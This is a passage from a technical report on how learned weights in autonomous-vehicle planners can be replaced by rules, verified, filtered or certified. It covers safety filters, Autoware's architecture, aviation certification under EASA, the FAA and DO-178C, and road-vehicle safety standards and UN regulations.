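The checks also apply only to the vehicle model used in the search. The researchers acknowledge that changing this model requires new weights. A heavy load or a wet road can change how the vehicle behaves while the model stays the same, so a checked set of weights could become unsuitable without anyone noticing.

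### Replacing the network with a rule

If a person sets the importance distribution by a rule, an engineer can explain every weight. The rule in *Vec-QMDP* oversamples hazardous intentions only for vehicles predicted to cross the car's route. The planner samples the other vehicles' intentions from the belief, so their ratios are 1 and the product of the ratios over all vehicles stays manageable.

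The rule matters a great deal because the planner scores each candidate trajectory on only eight futures. It draws 64 futures and splits them into groups of eight, one group per trajectory, so that it can finish within 14 milliseconds. If a cut-in has a probability of 0.01, eight futures drawn from the belief would all miss it in 92% of cases. With a sampling probability of 0.5, they would all miss it in 0.4%.

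However, this altered sampling begins only after the planner has chosen a manoeuvre, such as keeping its lane or changing lanes. The planner makes that choice using 64 futures drawn from the belief, and these miss the same cut-in 53% of the time. The rule then helps to choose a safer trajectory for the manoeuvre, but it can't replace the manoeuvre if it was a mistake.

Jin and colleagues used the same two stages in BoT-Drive, which they later renamed Hi-Drive. On 100 recorded scenes from Shanghai, their planner collided in 1% of runs when it refined trajectories with samples from the belief, and in none with importance sampling. Other planners had collision rates such as 1.7%, which is impossible with one run per scene, so the researchers must have run each scene several times, and the whole 1% could come from one difficult scene. They say their importance distribution is meant to cover events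 with a large effect on safety and efficiency, but they do not publish the rule that sets it, so others cannot check that rule.

A readable rule may still depend on a neural network we can't interpret. In *Vec-QMDP*, the rule relies on QCNet, a network that predicts the paths of other vehicles. If QCNet never predicts that a neighbour will cross the car's route, the rule leaves that neighbour's sampling probability unchanged. Hi-Drive avoids this by predicting with simple driver models, whose settings have plain meanings, such as a driver's preferred speed. But even with QCNet, the rule helps the engineer, who can compare a prediction with what the vehicle did next but has no observable correct value to check a weight against.

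It is hard to estimate how much performance a planner loses by using a rule instead of learned weights. Learning beat simple rules in both LEADER's tests and Waymo's ranking test, but neither test included a rule based on crossing paths, and the experiments with *Vec-QMDP* did not include a learned importance distribution. On a set of difficult scenes with reactive traffic, *Vec-QMDP* scored 84.2 out of 100, compared with 68.8 for a learned planner and 82.0 for the same planner with its trajectories refined afterwards. These scores show that a planner without learned weights can drive very well, but finding out whether learned weights would have made it better would require testing learned and rule-based weights in the same planner with the same number of samples.

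### Proving properties of the network

A verifier is a program that takes a range of inputs to a network and computes a range that is certain to contain every possible output. The invented score used earlier shows how this works:

score = 4 × max(0, 1 − gap) + 0.2 × closing speed

Suppose the gap is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres and the closing speed is between 4 and 6 metres per second. The first part of the score is between 0 and 0.4, and the second is between 0.8 and 1.2, so the score is between 0.8 and 1.6. These bounds hold for every combination of gap and speed in those ranges, while test drives can only check some of them. For a real network, the verifier repeats such steps through all the layers.

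The scores then pass through the softmax. A weight is lowest when its own score is as low as possible and all the others are as high as possible, as Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, set out:

lowest weight = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(highest other score − lowest own score))

A vehicle's attention weight is lowest when its own score is at its minimum and the other vehicles' scores are at their maximum, and highest in the opposite case. If one vehicle's score is between 1 and 2 and another's is between 0 and 1, the first vehicle's weight is at least 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 1)) = 0.50 and at most 1 / (1 + exp(0 − 2)) = 0.88. With 19 other vehicles that each score between 0 and 1, its weight is between 0.05 and 0.28.

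Such ranges are always correct but often too wide. Suppose both scores rise and fall with the car's own speed, so the first is always 1 higher than the second. The first vehicle's weight is always 0.73, but a verifier given only the two separate ranges still computes 0.50 to 0.88. Wei and colleagues reduce a related loss of precision with curved bounds, which follow the softmax more closely than the straight-line bounds in earlier verifiers. Tight bounds matter most inside a transformer, because each softmax feeds further layers and the excess width builds up.

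Verifiers allow this excess because exact answers are hard to compute. Even for the scores before the softmax, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Approximate verifiers are much faster. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) used one while a simulated aircraft was moving, to bound the output of a network that estimates the aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. Each step, including the safety check that followed, took 0.032 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor, but the images were only 8 by 16 pixels.

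An attention generator that works from a list of objects could be a similar size. If ten numbers describe each of 20 neighbours, it has 200 inputs, compared with 128 pixels in those images. LEADER's generator also has a memory, so a verifier would have to carry the ranges through many time steps, and the ranges would tend to widen at each step. Verifying a transformer with 41.4 million parameters, such as PlanT 2.0, would be a far bigger task than verifying the runway network.

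### Deciding what to prove

A proof needs an exact statement of what the network should do, which is hard to write for generated weights. For example, a requirement that any vehicle about to cut in get a weight of at least 0.3 depends on which vehicles will cut in, and the planner doesn't know that. As the cut-in example showed, the right weight also depends on the car's other options and on the number of samples, and very different weights can work equally well.

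Other properties are easy to state but too weak. The designer could require that small sensor errors never change a weight by more than 0.05, but a network that always gave vehicles cutting in a weight of 0.02 would pass. A rule that closer vehicles must get more weight would be wrong in Waymo's lane-change example, where the more distant vehicle mattered more. Adding "if everything else is equal" would fix that, but the rule would still not specify how much weight either vehicle should get.

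For a sampling generator, the most useful property is probably that no future gets a sampling probability far below its belief probability. Joint mixing already ensures this for a network of any size, with a few lines of code and no verifier. Proofs are more useful when the correct output is known. The network on the runway, for example, estimates a position, and that estimate should be close to the true position.

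### Filtering the planner's commands

A safety filter checks each command from the planner, whatever weights led to it, and changes the command only if it is unsafe. Many filters use a control barrier function, which gives every situation a number h that is zero or higher when the situation is safe. The filter allows h to fall only gradually:

h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now

Here γ is a chosen number between 0 and 1. Suppose h, the distance to the vehicle ahead minus a required minimum, is now 10 metres. If γ is 0.2, h must be at least 8 metres after the next step, then at least 6.4, and so on, so it can approach zero but not fall below it. If the planner's command would reduce h to 5 metres, the filter replaces it with the most similar command that keeps h at 8 metres or more.

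This works only if such a command always exists. Because a car's brakes are limited, the required minimum has to include braking distance. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second behind a vehicle travelling at 15, and both can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If both brake fully, the car needs (20² − 15²) / (2 × 6) = 14.6 metres more than the other vehicle to stop. If that vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead, h is already −4.6, and no command can guarantee avoiding a collision.

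To rule this out, the filter would have to keep the car at least 14.6 metres behind every slower vehicle in the next lane, in case one cut in. The car could then almost never overtake. Otherwise, the filter has to rely on a prediction that most neighbouring vehicles will stay in their lanes. A filter can therefore reduce the harm from a weight that is too low, but the weight still matters, because a planner that predicts the cut-in will slow down while there is still enough room.

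Designers can also put barrier functions inside the network. *ABNet* (2024) builds them into each attention head and offers a formal proof that the resulting commands are safe. Like a filter's guarantee, this proof covers only the dangers that the barrier functions describe.

### Errors in perception

Most safety filters assume they receive the vehicle's exact position. Rober and colleagues designed theirs for a position that comes from a neural network and may be wrong. At each step, a verifier computes a range containing every position the network could output if someone had altered the image by up to a chosen amount. The filter widens this range by the network's normal error and lets the planner's command through only if it is safe from every position in the range. Otherwise, the filter chooses the command with the best worst-case outcome.

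In a test of the filter, an aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second along a simulated runway 20 metres wide. Small changes to the camera images misled the network about the aircraft's position. The aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it when the filter was used.

The proof that the filter is safe relies on three assumptions. The alterations must be no larger than the chosen amount, the network's normal error must stay within the limit measured after training, and the range of possible positions must be narrow enough that one steering direction is safe throughout. If the aircraft might be near either edge of the runway, steering left and steering right could both be wrong. The filter can check whether the range is narrow enough only during operation.

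This kind of filter also needs a precomputed table of which states are safe. With 100 values for each variable, the table has a million entries for the aircraft's three variables and a trillion for six. A car surrounded by 20 moving neighbours has far too many variables for this method.

Bounding position error does not help with an undetected object. If the planner and the filter use the same list of objects and a cyclist is missing from it, neither will react. Suppose a detector misses one cyclist in 1,000. Two detectors that fail independently would both miss one in a million, but a filter that shares the planner's detector gives no protection when that detector misses one. In Motional's track tests, the emergency system could brake for the cyclist only because it had information that the planner lacked. Certifiers also consider this kind of independence when deciding how much credit to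 give a monitor.

### A filter that relies on attention

A robot arm presents a different problem, because a filter that treated every object as an obstacle would stop the arm from picking anything up. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decide which object the filter should ignore by using internal attention weights from the vision-language-action model that controls the arm. They looked for an attention head that concentrated on the object the arm was meant to reach, and chose the best one after four trial runs.

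While the arm moves, the filter adds up this head's attention to each object over recent frames and divides the total by the object's size in the image. If one object's result is clearly the highest, the filter stops treating that object as an obstacle. Otherwise, every object remains an obstacle. A control barrier function then keeps the gripper away from the obstacles.

The researchers compared this with no filter and with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it. The table shows averages over their four groups of simulated tasks:

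| Filter | Collisions, still obstacle | Task done without collision, still obstacle | Collisions, moving obstacle | Task done without collision, moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Position fixed at the start | 20.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| Guided by attention | 27.4% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

The attention-guided filter did much better with moving obstacles, but this is mainly evidence that tracking them helps, since the other filter did not track them. With still obstacles, the attention-guided filter did slightly worse than the filter that knew their exact position.

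The filter also failed to prevent collisions in more than a quarter of runs. Park and colleagues explain that it protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things. They add that errors in the measured shapes and positions of objects lead to collisions or excessive caution. In one group of tasks with moving obstacles, the arm completed 86.5% without a filter and 66.5% with this filter, although most of the unfiltered successes included a collision. Park and colleagues also simplified the barrier function, and describe the result as "a practical safety margin rather than a formal collision-free certificate".

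Relying on attention adds a risk, because the filter stops protecting an object if the head wrongly concentrates on it. Of 80 runs in which the researchers only recorded the attention, 36 failed, and the amount of early attention to the correct object separated failures from successes well (an area under the ROC curve of 0.93). The researchers suggest using this as a warning signal, which seems sensible. But it also means that the head is least reliable when the model is about to fail, so the filter and the model it supervises are likely to fail together.

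The filter uses attention only to pick out a single object, which PlanT's attention also did well. But false alarms did no harm in PlanT's test, whereas a mistake here removes a protection. For a car, a designer could avoid this by using weights only to add caution. The filter might keep a larger gap from a vehicle with a high generated weight, but it would never ignore a vehicle because its weight was low. A faulty generator could then make the car slower, but not less protected than with the filter alone.

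### Choosing among whole trajectories

A check can also reject a whole trajectory instead of adjusting a single command. Autoware is moving to this design, which its *Architecture 2.0* calls the generator-selector architecture. A generator is any program, rule-based or neural, that proposes trajectories. The selector collects the proposals, removes those that fail a safety check, ranks the rest and sends the best one to the controls. According to Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface*, Autoware uses this design because neural networks are black boxes, which makes it difficult to verify that their trajectories are safe.

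The built-in checks cover the vehicle's physical limits, map boundaries it must not cross, traffic lights and pedestrian crossings. These suit fixed rules because the map and the signals largely determine the right answer. A trajectory that ignored a vehicle about to cut in could pass all four checks. The ranking does account for a trajectory's risk, and developers can add their own checks, but a check for cut-ins would have to predict what the other driver will do.

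The selector can only choose from the trajectories it receives. If they all come from one planner with bad weights, they may all have the same fault. The design therefore includes a simple backup planner that follows the centre of the lane and needs no learned weights. Its trajectory has to pass the same checks and may also fail them, for example if the lane leads to a red light and the backup does not stop.

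Most of this is not yet in use. Autoware 2.0.0 does not start the selector or the backup planner. The user chooses either the rule-based planner or a learned one, and the learned planner proposes only one trajectory by default. A separate program still checks that trajectory before it reaches the controls, but if the check fails, there is no second trajectory to choose.

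## What do aviation certifiers require of a learned component?

Before a new aircraft can carry passengers, its maker has to show an aviation authority that its software does what it should and nothing else. The established methods for showing this about human-written code rely on someone being able to explain why each line is there. Nobody can explain the parameters of an attention generator this way, so authorities in Europe and the US are working out what other evidence to accept.

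### Approval under DO-178C

An international committee wrote DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Both the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept it. Developers break the requirements for a system down into more detailed ones until a programmer can turn each into code, and they record which requirement each piece of code serves. They then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. The worse the possible effect of a failure, the more the tests have to cover:

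| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set share of the code |

Suppose a requirement calls for an alert when another aircraft is less than 30 seconds away and within 600 feet in height. The code might be:

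if time < 30 and height difference < 600, sound the alert

A single test, with an aircraft 20 seconds away and 400 feet above, is enough for Level C because it runs every statement. Level B also requires a test in which the alert stays silent. Level A requires two such tests, one in which only the time is too long and one in which only the height difference is too large. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the first test would still pass, but both of the Level A tests for silence would fail.

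Measuring coverage also reveals code that serves no requirement. If a leftover line cancelled the alert below 1,000 feet and every test took place at 5,000 feet, the coverage report would show that the line had never run. A reviewer would then ask which requirement it served.

### Tracing requirements to parameters

A network can have the same kind of fault without any unused line of code for a reviewer to find. PlanT 2.0 swerved for roadworks in the opposite lane, using the same parameters that steered it correctly around roadworks in its own lane. No sensible requirement would ask for that swerve. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

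Tracing requirements to parameters fails for a similar reason. In the alert code, the number 600 comes from one requirement, and a reviewer can check it. In a network, training adjusts all the parameters together for everything the network does. Tracing 100 requirements to PlanT 2.0's 41.4 million parameters would produce a table of over four billion entries, nearly all of them "yes". A second network trained from another random seed could meet the same requirements with entirely different parameters.

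Researchers have looked for stricter kinds of coverage. Many networks contain steps whose output is either zero or positive, like the max(0, 1 − gap) in the invented cut-in score, so a tester could require both cases for every such step. This would take few tests, but a fault may depend on a combination of steps, and 100 steps have up to 2^100 combinations. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a 2021 talk on NASA research, Brat describes work on coverage for neural networks as being at an early stage.

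### AI levels and assurance levels

EASA (2026) set out four levels of AI system, based on how much authority the system has, in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The examples in the last column are invented.

| AI level | Role of the AI | A planner at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to a decision | Sorts recorded flights overnight |
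| 1 | Helps a person who decides | Suggests a taxi route to the pilot |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Taxis the aircraft while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human involvement at the time | Taxis an aircraft with nobody on board |

The level depends on what the whole system does, so the same attention generator could be part of a Level 1, 2 or 3 system. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says EASA expects no approvals before 2035 at Level 2 or 3A, where a person can still override the AI. He gives 2050 for Level 3B, where nobody can override it.

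A failure can be dangerous even at a low AI level. A system that only advises the pilot is at Level 1, but bad advice about which way to turn could cause a collision. EASA therefore also uses the assurance levels from A to D, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept networks only at levels C and D. This excludes a generator whose failure could by itself cause a fatal crash.

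### Learning assurance step by step

EASA replaces code tracing with learning assurance, which is meant to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected" and that the network performs well enough on new inputs. EASA adds a second V to the traditional V-shaped process, in which developers work down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The resulting W-shaped process covers data and training as well as the finished software.

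The first step is to define what the network is for and where it has to work. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the network needs its own operational design domain, more detailed than the whole system's. This domain lists the ranges of the inputs and how often different values occur. For a generator, it might specify up to 20 neighbours at speeds of up to 15 metres per second, and how often they brake or turn.

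Developers then collect data that represent this domain, check the labels, and divide the data into independent sets for training, validation and testing. Brat explains that neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so a network seems more accurate than it is if some are used for training and others for testing. His team split videos into blocks and discarded the edges of the test blocks. A developer testing a generator would similarly have to keep all the steps of one simulated drive in the same set.

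During training, developers document the network's design, the training procedure and the performance they need. Brat quotes a 2021 draft objective: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation guarantees." One simple guarantee comes from counting failures. If a network passes all of N independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Authorities expect major failures on a large aircraft to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, and catastrophic ones less than once in a billion. Showing the first by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, which is possible in simulation, while showing the second would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. DO-178C does not assign failure rates to conventional software, but this difference in test hours shows why evidence from testing is more credible at Level C than at Level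 A.

The guarantee also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Brat thinks this is reasonable for predicting how fast airliners climb, since future flights will be much like past ones, but not for recognising runways or paths in images. His team built test sets increasingly unlike the training data to see how far conditions could change before performance dropped too much.

Next, developers check the trained network against its requirements and test how it responds to small changes in its input. They can also use a verifier such as Prophecy, a NASA tool that Brat describes, which looks for rules of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output has this property" and then tries to prove them. For a generator, the hard part is still deciding what the property should be.

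In the last steps, developers move the frozen network to the aircraft's computer and test it there as part of the whole system. They have to show that the move did not change its behaviour. Suppose the aircraft's computer stores each generated weight in eight bits, which allows only 256 values between 0 and 1. These values are about 0.004 apart, so a weight of 0.001 rounds to zero. The planner would then never sample that intention, and its estimates would no longer be right even on average. Developers who compared typical weights could easily miss this, because rounding changes no weight by more than 0.002.

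### Explanations for investigators and for pilots

Learning assurance can show how often a generator fails, but an investigator also wants to know why a particular failure happened. EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, at the right level of detail and the right time. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, a March 2024 draft of future guidance, EASA puts explanations for developers and investigators under AI assurance and those for pilots and other users under human factors.

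Suppose the near miss had involved an aircraft taxiing at a busy airport. To reproduce the sampling probability of 0.02, investigators would need the generator's exact version, its inputs and the state of its memory. To reproduce the plan, they would also need the belief and the planner's random numbers. EASA's guidance includes recording data for accident investigation. This would take little space, about 66 megabytes an hour if the inputs and memory came to 456 four-byte numbers recorded ten times a second.

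Bezzecchi and colleagues list heatmaps, rules extracted from the network and more readable designs as possible ways to explain its outputs. Heatmaps that fail the randomisation test and surrogates that miss the high-weight cut-ins should not count as "reliable" under EASA's definition. An explanation would be better evidence if it predicted what the generator will do when an engineer moves the other vehicle closer, and a replay then confirmed the prediction. Werner and colleagues note that EASA does not prescribe tools and methods for meeting its objectives, so the applicant has to argue that the chosen ones are good enough.

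A pilot has no use for 20 weights, but a message such as "Slowing for the tug on the left", shown with the planned path, would be more helpful if it appeared early enough for the pilot to disagree. The evidence could come from a prediction study like CW-Net's. For a cockpit, the participants should be pilots with other work to do, and the planner should be wrong in some of the scenes. EASA warns that users may trust a system too much or too little, and that simply putting a person in the loop is not enough.

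EASA does not require a complete explanation of a network for approval, but where developers can't provide one, it expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their processing and decisions. Its best argument is that engineers can't be sure they have fixed a fault they don't understand. But learning assurance can sometimes help them find the cause, because developers record which data and settings produced each version. For example, they might discover that no training drive included a tug pulling out from behind a bus. They could then add such drives, retrain the network and test whether the fault had gone, even if they still couldn't interpret the parameters.

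### Drafts and law

None of these European texts is binding yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at AI levels 1 and 2, and EASA will extend it to reinforcement learning later. EASA told Halldale that safety-related systems may not keep learning in service.

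EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds non-binding guidance on reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems.

A second proposal is meant to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (Bailey) reported that EASA planned it for 2026. EASA's September conference paper lists NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 3 among the agency's recent work, but no second proposal or final specifications. That same month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described EASA as still moving toward requirements for specific domains.

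In the meantime, a developer can apply for approval under special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the existing rules do not cover. According to its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA was already using the concept papers this way. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has also drawn up a special condition for machine learning because it considers the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate. Dubois writes in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first European approvals may go to systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

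### A generator trained in a loop with its planner

Whether NPA 2025-07 or Proposed Issue 3 covers a generator like LEADER's depends on how it was trained. In supervised learning, a network learns from examples that pair an input with the right output. LEADER's generator had no right outputs, only a critic and the planner's own drives. This is much closer to reinforcement learning, so the generator would probably fall outside NPA 2025-07 and inside Proposed Issue 3. The same is clearly true of the network that chose cost weights for Zarrouki and colleagues' controller, since they trained it by reinforcement learning. Waymo's ranking model learned from labels, so it would count as supervised.

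A practical reason for treating the two kinds of training differently is that learning assurance starts with a data set that a reviewer can examine before training begins. In LEADER, the data change during training because the generator's weights affect how the car drives and therefore which situations it meets. A reviewer would have to examine the simulator, the training scenes, the planner and the critic instead. The number of samples would also have to be held constant, since the learned weights depend on it. EASA already expects developers to analyse the impact of moving to a different computer.

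A developer might try to avoid the problem by recording the trained generator's attention weights in many scenes and training a second network to reproduce them. This would count as supervised learning, but the labels would be only as good as the first generator. If that generator gave a vehicle cutting in a weight of 0.02, a perfect copy would too, and the test for correct labels would still pass.

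A better option would be to train the network on labels a reviewer can check. Luo and colleagues' rule for good sampling weights uses the mean and variance of the reward for each starting state, which a developer can estimate by running many simulations. A network could learn to predict both, and a fixed formula could then turn the predictions into weights. A reviewer who doubted a label could rerun the simulations. This design would fit the current European proposal much better than LEADER's does, although nobody has shown that it would drive as well.

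### The American approach and the joint standard

The FAA started with individual applications instead of general guidance. The first was a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, the training data and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded this in an issue paper, the document the FAA uses for questions that existing rules do not settle.

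Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. It is a useful precedent, but an easy case. The function is at Level D, where DO-178C requires no particular code coverage, so the agreement did not have to replace that evidence. The conventional algorithm also gave the correct altitude for every test, whereas no algorithm can supply the correct weight for a generator.

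The FAA has discussed six properties that developers should measure in the finished network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The first, precision, compares the network's output with the expected output in the data. A developer could easily measure the sensitivity of LEADER's generator but not its precision, because there are no expected values to compare with the attention weights it outputs.

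Both authorities are also taking part in work on a joint standard, which SAE International publishes as ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE as ED-324. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, gives a reason for the new standard similar to those above: people can't directly understand a network's design or trace it to what the system needs to do. The first issue covers only supervised learning, with no learning in service, up to Level C.

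The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. This criticism is fair, since a careful process can still produce a network that relies on a shortcut. But measurements of the finished network can also miss faults. PlanT 2.0's benchmark score did not reveal its fault with roadworks, which a reviewer might have predicted from its training data.

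| | EASA | FAA | ARP6983/ED-324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | General guidance, then rules | Agreement on each application | Industry standard |
| Highest assurance level so far | C | D, in the cruising altitude case | C |
| Reinforcement learning | In Proposed Issue 3 | Case by case | Left to a later issue |
| Status | Proposals, with special conditions in the meantime | Issue papers in use | Draft |

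The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and lists a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

### Neural collision avoidance

A developer can also design the system so that less depends on the network. For example, the collision avoidance system ACAS X advises pilots to climb or descend, among other maneuvers, using data calculated in advance. Werner and colleagues explain that these data are too large to store easily on currently certified aircraft computers. A neural network can learn to reproduce them in much less space, but it makes some mistakes.

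A combined design called Safety Net keeps the memory savings while ensuring that the advice stays correct. One way to do this is to run the network on every entry in the original table before flight and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the program first checks this list of exceptions and uses the network only if the current situation is not on it.

Suppose the table has ten million entries of one byte each, or 10 megabytes, and the network takes up 0.2 megabytes. (The numbers are invented.) Each exception needs five bytes, four for its place in the table and one for the advice:

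| Entries the network gets right | Memory for exceptions | Total memory | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.05 MB | 0.25 MB | None |
| 99% | 0.5 MB | 0.7 MB | None |
| 80% | 10 MB | 10.2 MB | None |

A less accurate network makes the program larger but not less safe. The developer doesn't need to explain the network or estimate how well it generalises, because the comparison has already covered every table entry. A reviewer can concentrate on the comparison and the code that checks the list, both conventional software. The network must still produce exactly the same outputs on the aircraft as it did in the comparison, and the program must match each real situation to a table entry, since two aircraft will rarely be at exactly the listed distances. Errors in the original table would also remain.

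A generator has no such table, but an independent monitor can check the plan that results from its weights. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 hours, and a conventional monitor fails to stop one in a million of these. If the two fail independently, a dangerous plan gets through once in a billion hours. The developer would then need only about 3,000 hours without a dangerous plan to support the planner's assumed failure rate, instead of three billion.

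The argument depends heavily on the planner and the monitor failing independently. If 1% of the dangerous plans come from a cause that also makes the monitor fail, such as an aircraft that neither detects, the combined rate rises 10,000-fold, to one in 100,000 hours.

When a failure would be catastrophic, aviation's system standard, ARP4754, lets developers build one of two independent parts to Level A and the other to a lower level, but not below C. Developers who pair a network with a Level A monitor might therefore be able to build the network to Level C, the highest level that EASA's guidance and the joint standard currently cover. However, EASA does not lower a network's assurance level just because the network is part of a larger system. The applicant would have to show that the monitor is independent of the network and can stop every dangerous plan in time, and EASA might still refuse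 the lower level.

Monitors can also check the network's inputs. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* covers this kind of monitoring for a network that detects other aircraft. If a generator's operational design domain allows up to 20 neighbours and 35 appear, a few lines of conventional code can switch the planner to sampling from the belief. Checking each input separately would still miss unfamiliar combinations, such as the warning sign without cones that PlanT 2.0 drove into.

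Jointly mixing the belief with the generated distribution would restore traceability. A requirement that no future's sampling probability fall below half its belief probability would trace to a specific line of code, which ordinary tests can check whatever the network does. If the planner also draws twice as many samples, a bad generator leaves it practically no worse off than having no generator. If the planner is already safe enough without the generator, the developer needs to show very little about the network. But in the cut-in example, the planner without a generator slows down only 63% of the time. A developer who relies on the generator to improve that figure is claiming safety credit for the learned weights and would need evidence that they are good.

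## How is a road vehicle's safety argued around an opaque component?

A carmaker can argue that a vehicle is safe without explaining every number its planner computes. It usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a car with a LEADER-type generator, the safety case must address the 0.02 sampling probability behind the near miss and similar weights that nobody has noticed yet. Four standards describe what a safety case should cover, and governments have begun to write the same approach into law.

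### Faults, and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation occurs and how easily a driver could still prevent harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. A driverless car's failure to slow when another vehicle cuts in would probably be rated D, because the crash could kill, cut-ins are common and nobody on board can step in.

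The software part of ISO 26262 uses a V-shaped process much like aviation's. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) repeats four reasons why learned software fits this process badly. Training twice on the same data can produce different networks, the data may leave out dangerous situations, the measured error rate may be unreliable, and people can't interpret the trained network. The standard calls for developers to trace software to requirements, which is as hard for a network in a car as for one in an aircraft. It does not require them to explain each output.

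If a flipped bit in the car's computer changed a weight from 0.3 to 0.02, that would be a fault, and ISO 26262 would cover it. But nothing malfunctioned if the network computed 0.02 as it was trained to. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality". Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun that hides an indicator, and then change the design or restrict where the car may drive. They also have to search for dangerous situations they don't yet know about. A triggering condition partly explains the bad behaviour because it identifies what in the scene led to it. An engineer can find one by changing the scene and rerunning the generator, without interpreting any parameters.

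ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), it addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by, among other things, "output insufficiencies". An attention weight of 0.02 on a vehicle about to cut in would be an example. The document describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a convincing safety claim, but it doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. A developer who wanted to use a saliency map as evidence would therefore have to justify that choice.

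UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case of an autonomous vehicle. It lists topics the safety case must address, including machine learning, and requires an independent assessment and continued monitoring once the vehicle is in use. It does not set a pass mark for road tests or require an explainable network. But if a developer claims that the generator is safe because its weights make sense, an assessor can demand evidence for that claim, as for any other.

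### The law in the UN, the EU and the US

In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are credible, monitor their vehicles in service and record safety-relevant data. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, says the rules emphasise a safety case and set no single performance limit. The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) shows that Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring.

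The rules exist in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the members on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the US. Members of that agreement are expected to start incorporating the rules into their own law, but can decline if they give a reason.

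Siddartha Khastgir, an expert quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the regulation technology neutral. It requires a manufacturer to show that the car is safe, whether a rule or a network chose the weights. This may change, because Japan proposed in October 2026 to consider whether systems that drive with a single AI model need their own requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises UN vehicle documents.

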